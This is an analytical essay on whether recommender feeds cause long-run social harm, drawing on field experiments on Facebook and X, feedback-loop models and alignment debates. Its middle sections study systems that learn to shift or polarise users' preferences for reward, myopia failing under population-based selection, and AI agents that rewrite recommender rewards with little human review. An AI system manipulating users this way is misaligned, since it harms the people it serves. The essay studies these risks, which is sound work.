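Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of some harm, and then a study that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance should fall to about 9% if the study would have detected a real harm nine times out of ten, but only to 44% if it would have done so two times out of ten. A good study of individual users might well detect a change in their mood over a few weeks, but it is unlikely to detect a slow change in institutions. If feeds led newspapers to write angrier headlines, people who never open a feed would read those headlines too, so comparing users with non-users would miss the change.

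Someone who started at 5%, however, would be at 4% after the less sensitive study, and would still have no reason to be alarmed.

Trivedi and colleagues object to waiting for proof. Writing mainly about how researchers should design much more capable AI, they answer an imagined critic who wants to see systemic failures before changing course. Recommenders are their leading example of what the critic overlooks. They say these systems have measurably increased polarisation and reshaped politics in ways that democracies are struggling to absorb, even though society has not collapsed. They add that waiting leads to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. By the time a technology's consequences are undeniable, people have built so much around it that it is hard to correct.

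Their claim about polarisation relies on two papers cited in passing, and it is compatible with Budak and colleagues' view that social media is not a primary cause. Their appeal to the Collingridge dilemma is more interesting, but it uses only half of the dilemma. The other half is that people who act early, while a technology is still easy to change, do not yet know which changes it needs.

It is also unclear how entrenched recommenders are. X has repeatedly changed its weights, so the ranking objective is evidently easy to revise. It is harder to change a business that depends on advertising, or the habits of people who have stopped reading newspapers. Trivedi and colleagues name network effects, dependence on infrastructure, and habit as possible causes of lock-in, and changing the weights would not remove any of them.

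### Changes that could make things worse

One might argue that because recommenders reach billions of people, any change to them is important whether or not they are doing harm now. Shah replied that without a specific problem to fix, there is "huge sign uncertainty", meaning that we don't know whether a given change would be good or bad on balance. If a change has probability *p* of helping, and would do as much harm if it failed as good if it succeeded, then

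expected benefit = *p* × size − (1 − *p*) × size = (2*p* − 1) × size

At *p* = 50% the expected benefit is zero, however many people the change affects. At 55% it is a tenth of the size of the effect.

Vendrov thought this was closer to the real disagreement than the evidence of harm was. He named three changes he expected to be hugely positive in most possible worlds, including those where recommenders cause no particular problem. Shah answered with ways each could go wrong.

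Vendrov wanted recommenders to optimise for what users thought, on reflection, of the content they had seen. A company could afford to collect perhaps thousands of these judgements and would have to train a model to predict the rest. Shah imagined the model failing on material unlike its training examples. It might learn that encouraging people to do what they want is good, and so promote posts that urge suicidal people to kill themselves. The people who supplied the judgements might also be unrepresentative, in which case the feed could steer other users away from mindless fun they wanted. Or people might be bad at judging, remove all the "unvirtuous fun", and then stop using the service because it was dull.

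Vendrov also suggested letting people tell a recommender in ordinary language what they want. Shah worried that someone who thinks the other side is terrible would ask for examples, get plenty, and never ask for evidence against that view. Polarisation might then rise much faster than under the old algorithm. Researchers could test this now that Meta lets people type what they want to see.

The remaining proposal was to open recommenders' internals to researchers. In Shah's story, outsiders find gender biases, the publicity is terrible, and the company gives up its recommender, although any replacement would look biased by some measure. X has since published much of its ranking code and still runs its feed, so a company can survive this kind of exposure. But the confusion over how many likes one report cancels suggests publishing code can spread false beliefs about it.

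Vendrov and Nixon had already listed similar dangers. A system that suppresses anger might suppress justified anger about a genocide, or about the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. A company could also use the same ability to increase anger. And people who came to trust well-behaved recommenders might hand more decisions to AI systems that do not deserve that trust. Vendrov and Nixon estimated a chance of about 30% that their model of the problem was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined their analysis.

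Another commenter suggested letting panels of citizens decide what a recommender should promote, such as content that bridges political divides. Shah thought this might help, but he could also imagine such a feed dropping political news, which nearly always divides people, and leaving the public ignorant.

Shah's stories are only possibilities, and he described himself as very uncertain. A company could catch several of these failures by trying a change on a small share of its users and reversing it if the results were bad. A trial would soon show that people found the new feed dull, but probably not that a country was slowly becoming ignorant about politics, so the uncertainty is hardest to reduce for long-run effects. None of this is a reason to think the effects are small. Several of the stories work only if ranking has considerable power over people.

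### Compared with what?

A feed's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened otherwise. Without the feed, people would still see a skewed sample of the world. Newspaper editors also have reasons to print complaints about cyclists, best-seller lists steer buyers towards books that already sell well, and people who choose their own reading often choose what they already agree with. If a feed shows people much the same material as these alternatives would, its ranking has changed little.

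Ted Sanders, who worked on Netflix's recommender at the time, commented on the post that he didn't know what Vendrov and Nixon meant when they asked why recommender systems were not already aligned. He was certain that people preferred the recommendations on Netflix and YouTube to a random selection, so he thought the systems were already aligned in that basic sense. Without a way to measure a higher standard, he could not tell whether anyone was making progress towards it.

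Someone replied that they had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because the recommendations made them spend more time there than they wanted. They proposed a different minimum standard, that users should be better off with the recommender than without it.

Sanders explained why it is difficult to find out what users want by asking them. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime. Few rate anything, and controls often fail because nobody uses them. He asked whether, if Netflix recommended what people say they want and more of them cancelled, this would show that they truly preferred not to subscribe. He also pointed out that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not hours of viewing, so in theory its interests differ from its customers' only if customers spend money on things they don't want.

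Dating apps are a counterexample to that last argument. Griffith's *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* describes an app that keeps finding people who are almost right. It can earn years of revenue from a customer who would have left after meeting a partner. Netflix has less reason to disappoint people, since someone who enjoys a film will probably want another. The gap between a company's incentives and its users' interests therefore varies with the service. This partly answers Shah's question of why altruists should expect to do better than the people already working at these companies.

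People have also proposed measures, such as asking users whether the service improves their lives and comparing the answers with how much they watch through autoplay. A company could give less weight to ratings from late in a long session and check whether users begin to search for things themselves. Griffith discusses a proposal by Forethought, a research group, to optimise for "long-term user endorsement". Vendrov believed that most companies would adopt a well-validated measure even if it somewhat reduced short-term growth, and he took Twitter's call for research on the "health" of its conversations as a sign of this.

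All of these measure a recommender's effect on its own user. Years later, someone might sincerely endorse a feed that had led them to despise half their country. A recommender could therefore serve each user's considered wishes and still do the kind of damage the long-run argument is about.

Recommenders are also not quite like older selectors such as newspaper editors. Thousands of editors make separate decisions, so newspapers in different towns can lead with different stories. A platform can apply one set of ranking weights in every town and change them all overnight. Users' own choices may also protect them less than one would hope. Young people in the University of Bristol's research said that tapping "Not interested" had limited effect, and that the feed counted their disagreement with a comment as interest. Researchers have to give similar people different feeds to learn how much difference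 ranking makes.

### Harms that fall short of catastrophe

Tristan Harris argues in *The Social Dilemma* that social media algorithms are an existential risk. One sceptic replied in 2020 that the harms the film describes, such as addiction, commercial surveillance, damage to teenagers' mental health and the spread of conspiracy theories, may be terrible but do not seem to threaten existential catastrophe. The only route to catastrophe the sceptic could suggest was surveillance powerful enough to establish a permanent global dystopia. People would have to use the data to rule, so the ranking algorithms would not be the main cause.

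In one of the worst cases, Amnesty International found that Facebook's systems sometimes promoted hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, more than 700,000 of whom fled abroad during the genocide. The genocide was a catastrophe for the Rohingya, but it did not permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Anyone who counts such events as steps towards an existential catastrophe has to explain how they would lead to one.

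On both Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and the risk-factor argument, a harm can matter by leaving a society less able to survive something else. The objection therefore rules out inferring existential catastrophe directly from serious social harm, but not the weaker claim that such harm could contribute to one. It also doesn't apply to people whose priorities don't depend on existential risk. Some people who prioritize existential risk still make an exception for recommenders, because so many people use them and companies have little incentive to fix them.

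### Effects that faster changes may overtake

Small shifts also need time to accumulate. In the earlier example of a feed that grows angrier by 1% a year, the ratio of angry to calm material rises by only about a tenth in ten years. If much more capable AI transforms economies and governments in that time, the difference might hardly matter. Even an advocate of work on recommenders has presented such work as an option mainly for people who expect AGI to take more than a decade.

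AGI could by definition do anything a recommender does and much more, so it is hard to see how recommenders could be the greater danger. Shah concluded that people whose main concern is AGI alignment should do whatever helps most with that, which he expected would not be work on recommenders. His advice is about priorities, so it would hold even if recommenders did considerable harm.

If AGI arrives soon, that weakens only the arguments that depend on effects building up over decades. Feeds could still be a risk factor, because they could leave voters and politicians badly informed just when governments are deciding how to handle advanced AI. But the evidence that feeds make such decisions worse on balance is still weak.

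More capable AI might also make recommenders more powerful. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that we may have avoided catastrophe so far only because current systems are limited, or because people have had little time to adapt to them. That is a reason not to assume future feeds will be as harmless as past ones. But if the danger comes from abilities that today's recommenders lack, their argument does not support the claim that software that only predicts clicks could change the long-run future.

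## How a system without goals can still push people in one direction

Software that only predicts clicks can still move people a long way, because the movement can come from the feedback loop between the software and its readers. A loop much simpler than any recommender, with no prediction in it, shows how this happens.

### A loop with no aim

The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn that starts with two balls, here marked "cyclists" and "puppies". Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball with the same mark, and repeats. The urn can model a feed if each ball represents a click. Each draw decides which topic the feed shows next, and the reader, who likes both topics equally, clicks on whatever appears.

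The first draw is a coin toss. If it comes up cyclists, the urn holds two cyclist balls and one puppy ball, so the chance that the feed shows cyclists next rises from a half to two thirds. One possible run goes like this:

| Click | Topic shown | Cyclist balls | Puppy balls | Chance of cyclists next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | Cyclists | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | Cyclists | 3 | 1 | 75% |
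| 3 | Puppies | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | Cyclists | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | Cyclists | 5 | 2 | 71% |

The share jumps about at first and then settles, because each click counts for less than the one before. With 7 balls in the urn, another click on cyclists raises their share from 71% to 75%. With 700 balls in the same proportion, it raises the share by 0.04 percentage points. Nothing pulls the share back towards a half, either. If *r* of the *N* balls are cyclists, then

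expected next share = (*r*/*N*) × (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1) + (1 − *r*/*N*) × *r*/(*N* + 1) = *r*/*N*

In a new urn, every final share is equally likely. On average, the cyclists' share stays where it is, and its movements shrink to almost nothing, so early luck determines the final value. If cyclists hold 7 of the first 10 balls, their final share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 93%. If they hold 70 of the first 100, it will probably be between 61% and 79%.

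If a reader ended up at 80%, anyone who looked at their records would conclude that they prefer posts about cyclists. The reader never had that preference, even though the records would be accurate.

If every reader has a separate urn, about half of them end up with more cyclists and half with more puppies, and the average across society stays the same. If all readers share one urn, as they roughly do with a list of the most popular posts, they all move in the same direction, but which direction is a matter of chance. A small difference in how often people click is enough to make the direction consistent. Suppose readers click on posts about cyclists 10% more often than on posts about puppies when they see them. In a feed that always showed equal amounts of both, cyclist posts would get 52% of the clicks. In the urn, ignoring chance, cyclist posts have about 65% of all clicks by the time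 they have received a thousand, and 78% by the time they have received a million. Their share keeps rising slowly towards 100%, and this happens in every town.

Most feeds rank posts rather than choosing them at random, which makes the feedback loop more extreme. Suppose two topics start with one click each, and the chance of showing a topic is proportional to the square of its clicks. After one more click on cyclists, the chance of seeing them again is 4/5, and further clicks on them raise it to 9/10 and then 16/17. There is a 54% chance that the topic that gets the first new click also gets every later one, which would never happen in the ordinary urn. Platforms also discard old records. If an urn kept only the last thousand balls, each topic's share would wander without settling until one topic disappeared, unless someone made sure that the feed occasionally showed the neglected one.

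### The same songs in eight worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested whether visible popularity has this effect on people. They built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these visitors into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

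The eight charts differed considerably, so the songs' appeal alone did not determine their rankings. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which came 26th among visitors who chose without seeing the download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. In these worlds, popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among the visitors who chose independently. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid, which is the change most like what a ranking system does.

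Appeal still mattered, as the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but results for the rest varied widely. In a follow-up experiment in 2008, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity chart partway through, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. Most songs then kept moving towards their false popularity, but the very best eventually recovered, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

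Music Lab is strong evidence that a popularity loop can change what people pick, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. It is weaker evidence about what people like. Visitors may try the top song because of its rank without their tastes changing, and they had little at stake in downloading a free song by a band they had never heard of. The best songs also recovered, which suggests that strong preferences can outweigh the loop's effect, at least when people can still find what they prefer.

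### When the model changes its own data

Unlike the urn, a recommender is trained to be accurate, but accuracy does not necessarily correct the drift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) explains why. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, if a recommender predicts that a reader will click on a video, it puts the video at the top of the feed, where a click is more likely.

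Their retraining rule takes whatever data people generate under the current model and finds the model that fits those data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ), with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the parameters of the model in use, *D*(θₜ) for the data people produce while it is in use, *Z* for one record from those data, and ℓ for the size of the model's error on that record. A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data people produce while it is in use gives back the same model.

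Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their formula also works for a feed with two topics, such as cyclists and puppies. The model predicts that a reader will click on a post about cyclists with probability ½ + θ. The true probability is ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is the reader's own leaning and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. For puppies, the signs are reversed. Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. The first model has no data and predicts 50%, but readers click 60% of the time. The next model predicts 60%, and the extra prominence raises clicks to 63%. The one after that predicts 63%, and clicks rise to 63.9%. The process settles at 64.3%, where θ = μ/(1 − ε).

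At that point the model predicts 64.3% and readers click 64.3% of the time. An engineer who checked the predictions against fresh data would find nothing wrong. But without the model's influence, readers would have clicked 60% of the time, so the model produced the other 4.3 points.

This calculation doesn't measure whether readers are better off, and a stable point can be bad for them. Suppose a platform puts a video series on the front page only if it predicts that at least 5% of readers will click. The series would get clicks from 8% of readers on the front page but only 2% at the bottom. Predictions of 8% and 2% would therefore both come true, because the prediction determines where the series appears. If the model starts with the lower prediction, readers never find a series that many of them would have enjoyed, and retraining on their clicks won't reveal the mistake. In a later survey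 with the same main title, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected under a stable model never contradict it.

The survey also distinguishes two ways a model can become more accurate. It can fit people's present behaviour better, which the survey calls learning, or it can make their behaviour easier to predict, which the survey calls steering. The retraining rule treats the current data as fixed, so it optimises only for learning, and any steering is a side effect.

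A system that took its own influence into account would move readers further than the ordinary retrained model does. In the two-topic example, ordinary retraining moves readers from 60% to 64.3% as a side effect. The model with the smallest error after deployment has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25 and moves them to 67.5%. It predicts 75%, which is too high, but its average squared error is 0.225, against 0.230 at the stable point, because more lopsided behaviour is easier to predict.

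The theory has limits as a description of real feeds. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges only if the influence is weak enough and the error function has a bowl-like shape, which the error functions of large neural networks generally lack. In their basic framework, the same model also always produces the same data, so if the company went back to its original model, readers would go back to their original behaviour. In the urn model, every click has a permanent effect. Real readers, and the writers who adapt to what ranks well, presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, but the theory doesn't establish where.

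### How far short-sightedness protects people

A system whose training ignores the later effects of its actions should have no tendency to seek those effects out. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how easily this protection fails. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as when a feed drives away the users whose clicks are hardest to predict. A system has an incentive to cause such a shift if the shift would improve its results, and the incentive is hidden if the system learns as though the shift would not improve them.

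Researchers built very small test environments in which the unwanted behaviour is easy to recognise. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, in effect playing against its own previous choice. Defecting always earns half a point more on the current turn but lowers the next turn's reward by a full point. They set the learning algorithm to ignore all future rewards, so it should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

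Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored higher and so multiplied, although each copy's training still ignored the future. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more common. The same thing happened in a test where a system could make its future task easier by giving a bad prediction now.

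Even without a population, the protection sometimes failed. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings. A Q-learning agent set to ignore the future still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last choice, so its estimates linked cooperating with the good results of having cooperated just before.

The third environment was a toy news service in which showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar articles, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Drift occurred under any recommender because the researchers had built it in. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused more change than others with the same accuracy.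 As a remedy, the researchers kept moving each copy to a different environment so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the small tests but poorly in the news service.

So a myopic system is fairly unlikely to learn to change people in ways that improve its later results, as long as the process that selects among systems is equally short-sighted. Companies usually select over a longer period. A company that tries two models for a month and keeps the one whose users stay more active selects for effects that neither model's training took into account. The same principle applies when people choose between a few models a month, but this is a much weaker search than selection among thousands of copies, so it probably finds only crude effects.

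Myopia does not protect against accidental harm. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, even treat short-sighted training as a source of long-run harm. They study chatbots, which are trained to give answers that people like immediately. An answer that saves a student effort gets a good rating even if a year of such answers leaves the student unable to do the work. They want training to take long-term well-being into account. This would address the accidental harm, but it would also give the system a reason to influence the user's future state, so much would depend on how well people had defined well-being.

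### Russell's claim that feeds make people predictable

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* that content-selection algorithms already do more than show people what they like. When an algorithm is designed to maximise clicks, he says, the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post that quotes this passage, calls the claim bold and surprising. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

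A feed could get more clicks from readers who are more predictable. Someone who clicks on 10% of political posts and 10% of sports posts will click on 10% of posts whatever mix of the two the feed shows. If that reader changed to clicking on 18% of political posts and 2% of sports posts, the average of the two rates would still be 10%, but a feed that showed only politics would get clicks on 18% of its posts.

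A feed trained only on the immediate click is never rewarded for making a reader more predictable next month, so Russell's argument does not work for the simple click maximiser he describes. The argument requires either reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to increase a total of rewards that can include later ones, or selection by an outer process of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied.

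Even a system that counts later rewards might not learn to change what people want. Showing people what they already want brings a large, immediate gain, while changing what they want brings a small, delayed one that would be hard to detect among all the other reasons people click. It is also easier to make someone's behaviour more predictable by giving them information than by changing their preferences. For example, if a feed introduces a reader to a channel they had never heard of, the reader may reliably watch its next ten videos. Click records alone aren't enough to tell whether a feed has informed someone or changed their preferences.

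In a later, more cautious paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022), Russell and his co-authors say that nobody has yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### What simulated readers can show

Carroll and colleagues worked with simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences. Each user's preference was a point on a circle, and all started near the same point. At each step, a user saw a selection of items, chose one, and then moved towards preferences that the expected future selections would satisfy more easily. In two regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from users who moved there.

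A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove the users into one of these regions. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, the users stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other region.

The researchers then scored the chosen items against three sets of preferences: those users had at that moment, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

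| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Plain reinforcement learning looks best in the first column of scores, which corresponds to an ordinary engagement measure. Judged by the users' earlier preferences, its choices were worthless. The penalised version gave up some engagement but did much better on the other two scores. This comparison is useful for a company that wants to check a recommender before releasing it, since the researchers also showed that a model trained only on past selections and choices could predict the shifts in users' preferences fairly well.

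In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a political news recommender. It made 30 recommendations to one of five simulated users, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever a partisan user saw a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

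With left-wing users, the recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying the user's type. It then mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, to get extra clicks on left-wing posts afterwards. It also exploited the right-wing users' reactions, but not the centrist's.

Showing a user opposing posts first can increase total clicks, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a strong-left user has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, and each right-wing post shown multiplies the first chance by 1.1, up to a maximum of 75%. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If the system instead showed seven right-wing posts first, those would get fewer than one click, but the 23 left-wing posts that followed would get about 17, for a total of about 18. A myopic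 system would never show the right-wing posts, because a left-wing post is always more likely to get the next click.

The two simulations show that a system can learn to change people without anyone telling it to, if people can be changed in ways that increase its reward, and if it gets enough practice and counts rewards far enough ahead. They are not evidence that deployed systems do this. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising reaction into their simulated users, and they used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy, which the more complex versions used in industry might not find. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. To apply the result to a real feed, someone would have to show that its readers react this regularly and that the reaction can be detected amid the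 noise in millions of people's behaviour.

### Planning or repeating what worked

Rohin Shah and Ivan Vendrov disagreed about how to describe such systems when discussing Vendrov and Nixon's post. Shah distinguished recommenders from the AI systems that worry alignment researchers, because those systems would act deliberately and make plans in unfamiliar situations. Vendrov thought this was the crux. He said that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning were still a small fraction of the total, but that they could certainly produce complex new sequences of actions towards an objective, and that they met new situations all the time because the world kept changing.

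Shah asked how he knew. In most cases Shah knew of, he thought reinforcement learning was better seen as repeating what had worked in the past. He thought the largest projects might be exceptions, such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, and the systems that mastered the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

The simulated news recommender suggests that Shah could be right about the mechanism, but that this wouldn't be very reassuring. Q-learning tries actions and gradually credits earlier ones for the rewards that followed, without modeling the user's mind or planning. By repeating what worked, it still learned to make users more partisan. It also had a form of agency, since it chose right-wing posts because of their effects. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits tampering only if it would have learned to recommend something else if its recommendations had not affected users'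 preferences.

The distinction between repeating what worked and planning matters more for which strategies a system can find. Without planning, a system can only find a strategy it has tried by chance many times, with the reward arriving soon enough to be connected to the cause. A planner could find a strategy that nobody had tried. A system that only repeats what worked can't learn to cause social changes that take twenty years, because it never gets to try again. Most reinforcement learning also discounts later rewards. If each step reduces a reward's weight by 1%, a click 500 recommendations from now counts for less than 1% of a click now.

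### Where "no goals" stops being true

Some of the largest recommenders no longer only predict the user's next response. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page, which uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of showing a particular ranking to a particular user. Its engineers build the reward from what users do over a session, and can choose from about a hundred signals, including watch time, survey answers and measures of whether people come back. This training can favour a video because of what the user does after watching it, so the system has agency in a limited sense, over roughly the period its reward covers.

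X's ranking model scores each post without seeing the other candidates. Generative recommenders remove this restriction. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou that generates a whole session's list of videos, choosing each one in light of those before it. Such a system could in principle place one video to prepare the viewer for another. Whether it learns to do so depends on whether its training rewards the session as a whole, and a list that fits together well is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

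The clearest break from earlier practice comes from AI agents that do the work of recommendation engineers. At YouTube, according to Wang and colleagues, one agent based on Google's Gemini models proposes changes to the ranking model and tests them on past data. Another tries the most promising changes on live traffic and records their effect on the company's most important business measures. The agents can also rewrite the reward. In one case they added a signal of whether a user is actively engaging with the site, which raised YouTube's overall measure by 0.05% and the measure for the affected part of the site by 0.17%. The agents run around a hundred experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers. The engineers now supply the initial idea and review the results.

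These agents choose changes for their expected results and choose differently when the results disappoint, so they have agency by any reasonable test. The setup also closely resembles the one in which population-based training overcame myopia, because in both an outer process selects models by later outcomes. If a change to the reward kept people on YouTube by altering their habits, the agents would record it as a success. The paper reports no evidence that this has happened, and its gains are small, with the largest at 1.1% on one part of the site and most below 0.25%.

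Companies differ in how much control over their recommenders they give to AI agents. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta that tested 1,097 changes to a system for suggesting searches and kept 325, after which people searched 0.23% more. Engineers there still set the objective and review the final model. They needed to, because an earlier objective had rewarded the agents for predicting obvious clicks, and the later, more successful model made pages load more slowly, which its objective did not take into account. *EvoRec* (2026) aims for a recommender that agents improve continuously "without human intervention", and reports 1.85% more revenue in a live test.

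Even these agents look only a few weeks ahead. YouTube's results take days or weeks to arrive, so its agents, like a click predictor, can't select for a change in a country's politics ten years from now. They could, however, find a habit that brings people back every day for two weeks, and a two-week test wouldn't show whether people would keep it.

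## What experiments on feeds have found about individual users

Simulated readers can change only in the ways their programmers allow. To find out how much feeds change real people, researchers randomly give some users a different feed and compare them with users who keep their usual one. As in the Music Lab experiment, random assignment rules out most other explanations for a difference between the groups.

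Researchers usually report an effect with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effect sizes that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, they say they detected no effect. Either the effect is tiny or the experiment was too small to detect it, and the width of the interval helps show which.

Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and their warmth towards the other. Participants rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People can become more conservative or more liberal without this gap changing, so some experiments also measure views on policies and current events.

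### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Meta worked with academics to run experiments on its platforms during the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some consenting users' ranked feeds for three months with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first.

People given the new feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active there. Guess and colleagues report that they saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil language on Facebook. But the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Other experiments from the same project reduced what people saw from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. Neither change affected attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's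 *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a podcast episode with Andrew Guess.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that the ranked feed in this comparison wasn't Facebook's normal one. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, and the original paper didn't report them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that began on election day, 3 November, and overlapped with the experiment.

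Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological feed. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the share under Facebook's normal ranking would have been only roughly 22% smaller than in the chronological feed (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). The actual correction should be smaller, because the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December and only a little over half of it came after election day. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

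This criticism is mainly about what people saw, but it also weakens the result on attitudes. The experiment compared the chronological feed with a feed that Meta had temporarily made calmer, so it was less likely to detect any polarising effect of Facebook's normal ranking.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their critics thought this was not enough, because the ranking had changed during the experiment. The editors of Science, which published the paper, wrote that the emergency measures might have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to Wall Street Journal text reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two of the paper's co-authors, objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly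 mentioned the measures.

Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way scientists register their plans before an experiment like this. Outsiders still don't know exactly when Meta made most of the 63 changes or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could adjust its ranking to look better if it knew it was being studied.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

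Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) avoided this dependence on the company in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 X let anyone choose between the ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each a feed for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

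About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The Meta experiment had tested only switching it off.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to the algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of Republican issues among people's policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
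| Consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Do not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on these questions than people who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. The shift seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

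People changed their minds about particular issues, but the researchers detected no change in affective polarization (dislike of the other side) or in which party people identified with. The estimate for the two combined was −0.004 standard deviations.

The shift probably reflects what X's algorithm promoted at the time. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. The number of liberal posts was slightly higher in the ranked feed, and the number of conservative posts increased by more. A platform that promoted other material might have moved people the other way or not at all, and X has since rebuilt its ranking around a model based on Grok. The experiment is therefore evidence that ranking can shift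 a group's opinions in one direction, but not evidence that it pushes people on each side further apart.

Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on the same index of attitudes. People who switched it off differed from those who kept it on by 0.017 standard deviations, and the reported *p*-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had fully reversed the effect of switching on, the difference would have been about −0.12, well outside that range.

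This is also the closest thing to a replication of the Meta result. The researchers made the same comparison on a different platform, outside an election campaign and without the company's help, and again detected no effect on attitudes. The emergency changes of 2020 therefore probably do not fully explain what Guess and colleagues found.

### The accounts people go on following

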